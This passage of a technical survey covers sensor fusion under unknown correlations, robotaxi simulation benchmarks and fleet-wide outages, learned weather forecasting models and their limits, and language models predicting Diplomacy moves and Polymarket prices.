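Because the weights add up to 1, the method can't count the same information twice. With two variances of 1, the result is 1 for any ω, so A's certainty does not grow when its own report returns. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) uses the method to combine several drones' estimates of obstacle positions, choosing the ω that minimizes overall uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) explains that the combined covariance is an upper bound on the true one. This holds only if P₁ and P₂ are large enough. If both vehicles understate the error of a shared map, the combined estimate will too.

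Covariance intersection can overstate the uncertainty of the combined estimate. If the two estimates with variance 1 were independent, the correct combined variance would be 0.5, but covariance intersection would still give 1. For the ten vehicles with ρ = 0.5, it gives σ² when the average has a variance of 0.55σ². Overstating the variance by a factor of 1.8 is a smaller and safer error than understating it by a factor of 5.5, as happens when independence is assumed. But a car that overestimates its uncertainty may wait for larger gaps in traffic than it needs.

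Covariance intersection helps more when the vehicles' views complement each other. Suppose one car approaches a junction from the south and another from the west, and each locates a cyclist with a variance of 1 across its line of sight and 4 along it. With equal weights, the method gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions, whereas assuming independent errors would give 0.8. Each car's variance falls from 4 to 1.6 in the direction where its own estimate was poor and rises from 1 to 1.6 in the other.

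Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no bound is better than covariance intersection's for two estimates if nothing is known about their correlation. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection isn't necessarily the best. Because guarding against every possible correlation loses precision, *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) concludes that it can be worth measuring the correlation instead. All these methods need a stated uncertainty for each estimate. A list of detections can include uncertainties, but a feature map usually doesn't, so covariance intersection fits late fusion better than the intermediate fusion that most recent systems use.

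A faulty sensor or a dishonest sender can also introduce false reports into a shared picture, and checking those reports against other views can limit the damage. In a simulated test by Zhao and colleagues, random noise in one partner's data lowered performance by only 0.7 points because other vehicles had seen the same places. Two filters meant to exclude untrustworthy partners lowered performance by 13 and 21 points, mostly by suppressing useful data from honest partners. The test did not include data designed to mislead the detector, and its simulated roads had far more connected vehicles than real roads do. A vehicle with only one partner can tell from a disagreement that at least one view is wrong, but not which.

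## Robotaxi fleets tested in simulated traffic

A robotaxi that knew the exact position of everyone around it would still have to predict how they will respond to its movements. Before a company installs new driving software in its cars, it tests the software in simulated traffic, where a wrong prediction or decision injures nobody. The test usually starts from a recorded scene:

1. Engineers take a map and the recorded movements of all the road users in the scene.
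2. They place a simulated car where the recording car was and let the new software drive it.
3. At each step, the simulator moves the other road users, either along their recorded paths or with a learned model that reacts to the car.
4. The engineers look for collisions, hard braking and other problems.

Replaying the recorded paths works only if the new software drives much as the old software did. Suppose a car was travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. In the test, the new software brakes at 3 metres per second squared because a pedestrian might step into the road. Nobody braked in the recording, so the replayed car behind keeps its speed and hits the test car after 3.7 seconds. The new software fails the test for a sensible decision, even though a real driver behind it would probably have slowed down.

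*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) warns that drivers replayed from recordings appear much more aggressive than real ones because they never give way. Simulated drivers that follow simple rules are too accommodating, so software that cuts in recklessly can look safe because they make room for it.

### The Sim Agents Challenge

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, set up the Sim Agents Challenge in 2023 to encourage more realistic simulations of road users. Each entry is a model that receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, then generates 32 possible eight-second futures for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It predicts each future in 80 steps of 0.1 seconds, using its earlier predictions as input for later steps. Waymo's official rules, *Sim Agents*, also require the model of the other road users to be separate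 from the model of the test car, so in principle engineers could connect new driving software without retraining the traffic model.

Each scene has only one recorded future, though many were possible. The score therefore measures how probable the recorded future is, based on the 32 simulated ones. For speed, the scoring program puts a road user's 2,560 simulated speeds (32 futures of 80 steps) into a histogram and looks up the probability of each recorded speed. It does the same for nine other features, including acceleration, distance to the nearest object and, since 2025, driving through red lights. For collisions, it counts the futures in which the road user collides. If the recorded car did not collide and the simulated one collides in 2 of the 32 futures, the collision score is about 30/32, or 0.94. The overall realism score is a weighted average of the feature scores, and higher is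 better.

Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1, because the recorded speeds are spread over several bins of the histogram. In 2023, such a copy scored 0.722, the best entry scored 0.645, and a model in which everyone kept the same speed and direction scored 0.287. Waymo has since changed the metrics, so later scores aren't comparable with these. For the 2025 version, Wizwand's third-party list *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025* ranks SMART-R1 first with 0.7858, and the next ten entries are within 0.0044 of that score. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced SMART-R1. Another Wizwand page, *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, gives a best score of 0.7865 without naming the method. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is holding no formal competition in 2026 but still accepts entries.

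### Realistic on average, wrong about crashes

A high realism score does not mean that the simulated traffic is safe or that its crashes are realistic. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested CAT-K, a traffic model with a realism score of 0.7647, a collision rate of 4.7% and an off-road rate of 12.5%. When they added rules to steer the road users away from bad behaviour, the collision rate fell to 4.2%, but the realism score also fell, to 0.7611. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score also had a higher collision rate than its rivals.

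Errors in the recordings explain part of this mismatch. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse examined 5,000 recorded scenes and found an apparent collision in 4.2% of the trajectories and an apparent departure from the road in 16.3%. Since the recordings show ordinary driving, the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors. But collisions and road departures make up half the score, so a model loses points if it doesn't reproduce the apparent ones. Cornelisse calculated that a driver who never collided or left the road, but otherwise matched the recordings, would score 0.72 and rank 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports a similar problem in about 6% of the scenes reviewed.

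Real crashes are almost absent from the data. Montali and colleagues describe a dataset drawn from 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, or about 574 hours of driving. If the recording cars averaged one serious crash every 10,000 hours, the dataset would have only a 6% chance of containing any.

The score would also hardly change if a simulator got the crash rate badly wrong. Suppose a car crashes in one of every 100,000 real eight-second scenes. One simulator never produces a crash, and another produces crashes ten times too often. Collisions have a weight of 0.25, so the simulators' overall scores would differ by about 0.00002, far less than the 0.0044 between first and eleventh place on the leaderboard. But a company that used them to estimate its crash rate would get zero from the first and ten times the true rate from the second.

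The challenge also leaves out road users who enter after the scene begins, such as a child who runs out from behind a van. Wang and colleagues describe another gap, caused by the recording car's limited view. If a car ahead brakes for an obstacle hidden from the recording car, the data contain the braking but not its cause, and the model may learn to brake for no reason. Data pooled from several vehicles might show the obstacle. To correct such behaviour, the researchers generated several futures from the same starting scene, used rules to mark unreasonable moves, and trained an evaluator to recognise them. Using the evaluator to make such moves less likely during simulation reduced collisions by 31.2% and traffic violations by 33.2%, without retraining the traffic model.

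Engineers can also produce dangerous driving deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur in the recordings. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) give every simulated driver adjustable settings for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Turning up the safety setting made the drivers steadily safer, but they warn that such results need a separate check of whether the movements are physically plausible. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests the same driving software against several kinds of simulated traffic, including aggressive and cautious drivers. Software that is safe with only one kind may be relying on a quirk of that simulator.

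### Simulating events that nobody has recorded

The Sim Agents Challenge represents road users as moving boxes, so it can't show whether a car's sensors would detect them. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates both camera images and LiDAR data. Waymo adapted it for driving from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which learned from a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce the LiDAR data its cars would record.

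Engineers can change the robotaxi's route or driving commands to test, for example, whether it could safely have kept going where it gave way. They can also rearrange the road layout, traffic signals and other road users, or use a written description to change the time of day or weather or to create an entirely new scene. The model can convert ordinary dashcam video into the camera and LiDAR data that a Waymo car would have recorded. Waymo says a more efficient version can simulate longer scenes, such as two vehicles negotiating a narrow lane.

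The company's main argument for the model is that it can generate events too rare to record in large numbers. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road, a truck facing the wrong way and a flooded street with floating furniture. Engineers can repeat such a scene with small changes as often as they like. But the announcement contains only examples and descriptions, with no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

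Simulations of rare events are also the hardest to validate. Engineers can compare a simulated street with recordings kept out of the training data, but if no Waymo car has ever driven near a tornado, they have no recording to compare with a simulated one. Ordinary video shows what a flood looks like, but not how floodwater reflects laser pulses, how deep it is or when a car loses its grip, so the model probably extrapolates its LiDAR data for a flood from other scenes. Engineers could test parts of the prediction separately, for example by driving past a shallow pool on a test track. They could also withhold all recordings of a less rare event, such as snow, from training and check whether the model predicts them correctly. Neither test would show how other drivers behave in a tornado.

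A simulated failure is still useful, as in the Gemini Robotics tests, because engineers can check it under controlled conditions. But a car that stops before reaching simulated floodwater may do so only because the simulated water is easier to detect than real water.

In May 2026, within months of the announcement, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. These incidents show that a company can simulate a hazard well before its cars handle the real one reliably. They aren't evidence that the world model was inaccurate, because it isn't known whether Waymo had tested either version of the software on simulated floods.

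### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 homes and businesses lost electricity. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped before or in the middle of junctions, some with their hazard lights flashing. Other drivers had to swerve around the stopped cars, and Waymo suspended its service.

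Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns to go. Sometimes a car also sends the company's staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. On that Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion.

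GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarizes a Fast Company investigation of hundreds of pages of city records. Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, about once for every four or five dark signals they crossed, though some stops may have had other causes. Workers had to clear about 60 cars from the roads by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times.

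A rough calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company relies on about 70 remote operators, who advise the cars but don't steer them. Suppose these 70 operators support 1,000 cars and each request takes one minute to answer. All the figures except the number of operators are invented.

- On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every 120 minutes of driving. The operators receive about eight requests a minute, so at any moment about eight cars are standing still, each for one minute.
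- During a power cut, each car asks once every ten minutes of driving. The operators can answer only 70 requests a minute. The number of waiting cars therefore grows until only 700 cars are still driving, since 700 cars produce 70 requests a minute. The other 300 stand still, for an average of 4.3 minutes each.

Each car now sends requests 12 times as often, but about 36 times as many cars are standing still. With 91 operators, hardly any car would have to wait for an answer, and only about 91 would be standing still at any time. The calculation leaves out the traffic jams that stationary cars cause, which would delay the other robotaxis and the staff sent to move the stopped cars.

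### Acceptable in one car, harmful in a fleet

A test of one car at one dark signal would have revealed little wrong with this design. The car would stop, ask for confirmation, get an answer within a minute and drive on, which is an acceptable delay for a second opinion. Such a test assumes that an operator is free, much as each agent with the shared account assumed that the other would not spend. An eight-second simulation with a single test car can't reveal the problem either, because it contains no operators and no other robotaxis. A suitable test would have to run for hours and model the whole fleet, the operators and the city's traffic together.

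Average failure rates can hide the problem too. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each get stuck on one day in 1,000. If the causes are independent, about one car gets stuck each day, and a tow truck can deal with it. If all the cars run the same software and fail for the same reason, all 1,000 might get stuck together about once in three years. The average per car is the same in both cases, but no city has 1,000 tow trucks waiting. Correlated errors also made the average of many vehicles' estimates less reliable than it seemed. Human drivers make mistakes during a power cut too, but they don't all stop and need help from the same office at once.

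Three days after the outage, Waymo announced a fleet-wide software update, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported. Waymo said the update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company also promised better emergency procedures and more training for police and fire crews. In March 2026, Waymo told a hearing in San Francisco that it had also improved its ability to call in extra staff, according to Blasting News.

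Fewer requests for confirmation would shorten the queue but also reduce human checks. If the new rule for dark signals were wrong at a certain type of junction, every car in the fleet would make the same mistake there. Human checks can also fail. Blasting News cites a case in which a remote operator told a robotaxi to drive past a school bus with its warning lights flashing. The safety researchers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman argue that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. In the Reuters report *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), Koopman called the outage a warning of what an earthquake could bring.

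### Fleet failures in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on busy roads in Wuhan. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that nobody was hurt, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars operating in the city.

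The police initially spoke only of a "system failure". 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers. Each car then followed its "minimal-risk" procedure and stopped where it was. Stopping may well be the safest choice for one faulty car on a quiet street, but dozens of cars stopped on main roads, including an elevated one, causing traffic jams and several rear-end collisions. A draft Chinese national standard would require a self-driving system to handle such situations by itself when its connection or remote assistance fails. The authorities suspended robotaxi permits for several months. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported in July that the permits were in force again.

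Cars that run the same software can also share an ordinary driving error, even if no car affects another. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). Shared software is also an advantage, because one successful update can correct the error in every car.

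Operators can also contain a failure that affects every car by limiting the number on the road. Waymo tracked the forecast and reduced its fleet before heavy rain reached San Francisco on 18 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in the city, and the company paused the service at about 11 a.m.

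## Weather forecasting with learned models

Waymo could reduce its fleet before the rain arrived because forecasters had predicted it. Weather suits learned models unusually well because records of the whole atmosphere go back decades, instruments around the world feed data into shared systems, and forecasters can compare every prediction with what happened. A forecast also doesn't affect the weather, whereas people may change their plans when they hear one.

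*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the data behind Google's latest forecasting model. Much of it comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, from 1959 onwards. The researchers added measurements from roughly 5,000 airport stations and 15,000 other ground stations, along with about 3,000 reports an hour from ships and buoys. The model's predictions were strongly biased in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas, until the researchers filled in estimated values at 2,000 random locations per hour.

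### From observations to a starting state

No set of instruments measures the whole atmosphere, so forecasters combine new observations with an earlier forecast. This is data assimilation, a form of re-anchoring that corrects the old prediction instead of dropping it. Suppose a model predicts 10°C at some place, with an error variance of P = 4, and a thermometer there reads 13°C, with an error variance of R = 1. The corrected temperature is

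forecast + K × (reading − forecast), with K = P/(P + R).

Here K is 0.8, so the correction is 2.4 degrees and the new estimate is 12.4°C, with a variance of 0.8.

Weather services correct millions of linked values at once. In a common method, 4D-Var, they search for the starting state x₀ that minimizes

(x₀ − x_b)ᵀB⁻¹(x₀ − x_b) + Σ (y_t − H(x_t))ᵀR⁻¹(y_t − H(x_t)).

The first term penalizes departures from the earlier forecast x_b. The second penalizes mismatches between the observations y_t over the next few hours and the states x_t that the model predicts from x₀. The function H converts a predicted state into what an instrument would measure. The matrices B and R describe the expected errors of the earlier forecast and the observations.

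Meteorologists call an estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given time an analysis. Learned models usually train on analyses and start their forecasts from them, so they inherit any bias the analyses contain. According to Rasp and colleagues, the most recent global analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old.

### How a learned model steps forward

Physics-based models calculate the next state of the weather from equations for air, heat and moisture, while learned models predict it from patterns in past weather. WeatherNext 3, a learned model, takes two analyses of the atmosphere six hours apart and the 12 latest hourly satellite images, and predicts the next six hours as one block. Running 60 of these steps in sequence produces a 15-day forecast. Random noise alters the network slightly at each step, so every run differs. A full forecast is an ensemble of 64 runs.

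Speed was an early attraction of learned weather models. *GraphCast* (2022) reported that Google DeepMind's model of the same name produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and was significantly more accurate than the best operational single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast made one forecast per starting state, while GenCast, which DeepMind published in 2024, used a diffusion model to produce an ensemble of forecasts.

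Researchers score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average distance between the runs and the true outcome, minus half the average distance between two runs drawn at random. A lower score is better. Suppose the true temperature is 20°C and an ensemble of two runs predicts 18 and 22. The runs are off by 2 on average. Two random draws pick the same run half the time and otherwise differ by 4, so they differ by 2 on average, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1. If both runs predicted 22, the score would be 2. Spread therefore lowers the score when the forecast is uncertain, but too much spread raises it.

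### Skill compared with physics-based forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system, IFS. The version that makes a single forecast became operational on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it outperformed IFS for the vast majority of variables and lead times. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, which makes 51 forecasts per run, followed on 1 July 2025. ECMWF reported that it improved on leading physics-based models by up to 20% for measures such as surface temperature, even though it used a 31-kilometre grid and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble used a 9-kilometre one. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the learned ensemble could be worse higher in the atmosphere, for example at predicting temperature at a pressure of 100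 hectopascals, roughly 16 kilometres above the ground. ECMWF replaced both learned versions with a second generation on 12 May 2026.

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's learned and physics-based ensembles on wind speed ten metres above the ground. Without statistical corrections, the physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every lead time tested, both in CRPS and in how often its predicted range contained the true value.

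Google released WeatherNext 3 in September 2026. In tests by Rasp and colleagues, its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was lower than that of other systems by the amounts shown in the table.

| Forecast | Compared with | Checked against | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-air conditions, first week | AIFS ENS, second version | Analyses | About 10% |
| Upper-air conditions, medium range | WeatherNext 2 | Analyses | About 5% |
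| Temperature near the ground, short lead times | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | Stations left out of training | Up to 40% |
| Rain, short lead times | WeatherNext 2 and the physics-based ensemble | Satellite estimates | Up to 60% |
| Rain, short lead times | The same two | US ground radar | Up to 30% |
| Rain, short lead times | The same two | Rain gauges | Up to 10% |

The 5% gain over WeatherNext 2 lets the model forecast about six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Forecasting has traditionally gained about one day of lead time per decade. The measured gain for rain depends heavily on the data used to check it, and the largest figure comes from satellite estimates that were also used to train the model. The comparison with AIFS ENS covered only six weeks in the summer of 2026. These are the developer's own results, but Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced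 and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reports that live evaluations by an outside company, Brightband, also ranked the model first.

Learned models have also improved forecasts of tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its three-day cyclone forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

### Whether the stated probabilities are right

A robotaxi company deciding whether to take its cars off the road needs a reliable probability as well as a likely outcome. If a withdrawal costs 10 and a flood would cost 100, the company should withdraw the cars whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. An ensemble with too little spread might give a 5% chance when the true chance is 15%, and the company would then leave its cars on the road when it should withdraw them.

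Rasp and colleagues compared the probabilities their model, WeatherNext 3, gave for at least 1 millimetre of rain in six hours with how often that much rain fell. Its probabilities matched the observed frequencies better than those of WeatherNext 2 or the physics-based ensemble, which were both overconfident. The match remained stable over all 15 days. However, the check used the same satellite estimates as the training. The rain tests also covered thresholds only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, because heavier rain was too rare to score reliably, so they don't establish whether the probabilities are right for downpours that flood streets. For cyclones, the spread in WeatherNext 3's predictions of wind strength and storm size was generally too small, and this problem was worse than in WeatherNext 2.

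Good probabilities for each place don't guarantee that a single run is realistic. Training rewards accuracy separately for each variable, place and time, so it doesn't fully constrain how the model combines them. Some runs of WeatherNext 3 contain hexagonal patterns that reflect the model's internal grid, and its station temperatures can jump from one six-hour block to the next. The combinations would matter to a power company with one repair crew and two towns in a storm's possible path. A 50% chance for each town could mean that the storm will hit exactly one, or that it may well hit both. Rasp and colleagues found no systematic loss of skill when they scored rainfall over larger areas, so the combinations appear mostly sound.

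### Why better measurements may buy only a limited extension

If forecast errors double every two days and a forecast becomes useless once its error is 16 times the starting error, the forecast stays useful for four doublings, or eight days. If better instruments halved the starting error, the error would need one more doubling to reach the same level, and the forecast would stay useful for ten days. Each further halving would add another two days, so forecasts could in principle reach as far ahead as anyone wanted.

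In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that each halving of measurement error extends the useful forecast by less than the one before. Very small errors are errors in small features, such as individual clouds. They grow much faster than errors in the position of a large storm, and then spread to larger features. If the first halving adds two days, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on, the total gain never reaches four days.

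| Times the starting error is halved | Doubling always takes two days | Each halving buys half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 days | 8 days |
| 1 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 12 days | 11 days |
| 3 | 14 days | 11.5 days |
| 10 | 28 days | just under 12 days |

In the last column, no instrument could extend the forecast beyond 12 days, because the sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … never exceeds 4. Researchers now call this rapid growth of tiny errors the "real" butterfly effect.

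The usual estimate of how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model. In one later estimate, cutting the starting error tenfold would extend skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Others put the limit at 17 days there and above 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts removes some of the random error and has given skill up to about 23 days. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* still describes forecasts of average conditions three and four weeks ahead as very challenging.

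### Longer forecasts with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested whether a better starting state would let a learned model make useful forecasts beyond two weeks. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the network to calculate how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The mean squared error after ten days fell by 86% on average, and in a subset of 61 forecasts useful skill lasted 27.5 days. The changes to the starting state were no larger than the typical error of an analysis, which is an estimate of the atmosphere's state at a given time.

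Nobody could have issued these forecasts in 2020, because the adjustments to the starting states required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim argued that the forecasts showed the atmosphere to be predictable for longer than two weeks. But adjusting the starting state can also compensate for errors in the model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, another learned model, the average improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%.

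Their follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes the longer limit less certain. The researchers kept the starting state fixed and adjusted a small correction to GraphCast's weights. This reduced error over ten days by 76%, nearly as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. A good fit to past weather therefore isn't enough to tell whether the starting state or the model was wrong. With a separate weight correction for each day, the reduction reached 87%, but the researchers warn that this may be overfitting.

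Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under this rule, the benefit of the new starting states fell from 79% to 31% in GraphCast but rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. Much of the original gain evidently came from compensating for GraphCast's errors. The search had exploited the model much as a planner does when it searches over actions. Checking against a second model helped expose this, though both models learned from ERA5 and may share some of its errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that the 30-day result reveals a longer limit on predicting the real atmosphere.

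### Learned models and the butterfly effect

Experiments inside a learned model can test Lorenz's argument only if tiny errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles that started from slightly different states. In two physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the learned models, small and large differences grew at the same steady rate, as in the middle column of the table above. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found a similar gap in four recent learned models, which spread errors correctly to larger features over time but reproduced the fast early growth poorly.

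Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, which leave out small features and rapid changes. They tested this on a simple system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on the complete data. The second network was less accurate because it reproduced the rapid error growth.

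Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. It consists of separate networks that step forward by 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours. Repeated 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but repeated one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, and tiny differences grew rapidly with the one-hour steps. Forecasting in one-hour steps also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add a new error. The one-hour network produced more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible, so a defect in that network probably caused part of the rapid growth.

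A model can thus predict large weather systems well without reproducing the process that ultimately limits predictability. Vonich and Hakim offer another interpretation, that small errors barely affect large weather systems in the real atmosphere either. Until researchers settle this, a learned model's long forecast horizon is weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable that far ahead. Forecasters also can't rely on tiny changes to the starting state to produce a realistic ensemble from such a model. WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS instead learn how much random variation to add by comparing their ensembles with past weather.

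### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A learned model's good average scores are weak evidence that it can predict the rare storms that do the most damage. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 from a model's training data, then tested it on storms of Category 5, the strongest class. Its general forecasts remained about as good as before, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to predict the strength of the Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at predicting them there, evidently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

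*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) responds to this and other critical tests by evaluating three recent ensemble models, including GenCast, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models among them had a larger advantage over ECMWF's physics-based ensemble near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is good evidence that learned models are useful for cyclones in general, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, because these models' training data included strong storms. Their predicted storm intensities also stayed close to those in ERA5, whose coarse grid smooths out the strongest winds.

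Learned models have a similar weakness with extreme rain. When Storm Hans struck the southern Alps in April 2025, up to 446 millimetres fell in 24 hours. In the example runs that ECMWF published, both of its ensembles predicted the overall pattern correctly but underestimated the peak, and the learned ensemble underestimated it more. ECMWF considers the learned ensemble's coarser grid a likely reason.

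Learned models can still generate storms that nobody has observed. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the model, the storm then turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Emergency planners could use such scenarios, but as with Waymo's simulated tornado, there are no observations to check the details against.

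### What carries over to agents that plan

Agents can adopt much of this routine. A robot team can correct its estimate of the current state with every new observation, weighting each by its expected error. Frequent correction helps in weather forecasting, where starting a new WeatherNext 3 forecast every hour instead of every six hours gained two to three hours of lead time for rain. Developers of agents could also publish how well their models predict. ECMWF publishes the skill of its forecasts over the years, and WeatherBench 2, a shared benchmark, lets researchers compare models on the same data.

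The good record of weather models is harder to transfer to models that agents use for planning. Weather models predict the next state from past states, with no action as input, so their accuracy doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of an agent's choices. Forecasters also measure calibration on situations that arose naturally, whereas model exploitation can lead a planner to favour actions for which nobody has measured calibration.

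Weather services can learn from a wrong forecast however people act on it. If a flood warning keeps Waymo's cars in the depot and no flood comes, rain gauges still show the error. A planner that wrongly rejects an action gets no such correction, because it never observes the action's outcome. *Dual-Frontier* analyses such a case.

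## Diplomacy and Polymarket: predicting what other actors will do

An agent that trades in a market or competes with rivals has to predict other actors' decisions, unlike a weather forecaster. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such settings event worlds in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. An event world has at least two actors and can change while the agent does nothing, and the agent sees it only through a log of actions and observations. Medical treatment is one of their examples, since an illness develops between visits and the patient may miss doses.

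This section covers tests of language models as world models of the board game Diplomacy and the betting market Polymarket. In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets across a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, then carry them out simultaneously. The rules involve no chance, so a program called a rules engine can compute the next board exactly from the current board and all the players' orders. On Polymarket, people bet on future events by trading shares priced between 0 and 1, and the price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. The market has no rules engine, because prices also depend on news, traders' beliefs and standing offers missing from the log.

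### Two questions in one prediction

Ni and colleagues gave the models two versions of each prediction task. In one, the model receives the orders of all the actors. In the other, it receives only the agent's own orders, as it would if the agent were testing a move in advance. The second task combines two predictions:

P(next observation | log, own action) = Σ P(others' actions | log, own action) × P(next observation | log, all actions).

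The sum runs over every combination of actions the others might take. The first factor predicts what the others will do, and the second predicts how the world will respond. In Diplomacy the rules fully determine the second factor, so the only uncertainty is about what the other players will do.

Uncertainty about each player's orders compounds quickly. Suppose that an agent has six opponents and predicts each one's orders correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It predicts all six correctly only 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the time. In the other 74% of cases, even a perfect rules engine will compute the wrong result, unless the mispredicted orders happen not to affect it. To be right about all six 80% of the time, the agent would need an accuracy of about 96% for each. The chance of being right about all six is higher if the errors tend to occur together, for example because all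 six players either follow a standard opening or depart from it.

### The next board and the next price

The researchers fine-tuned two open language models, Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-8B (8 billion), on 20,000 examples from each world. A Diplomacy prediction counts as correct only if the whole next board is right. For Polymarket, the model has to predict whether the price will fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions by Qwen3-8B.

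| Situation | All orders known | Only the agent's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, all phases | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Diplomacy, movement phases | 30.8 | 1.8 |
| Diplomacy, retreats and adjustments | 100.0 | 40.0 |
| Polymarket, all cases | 65.5 | 60.2 |
| Polymarket, at least two orders from other traders | 60.5 | 55.9 |

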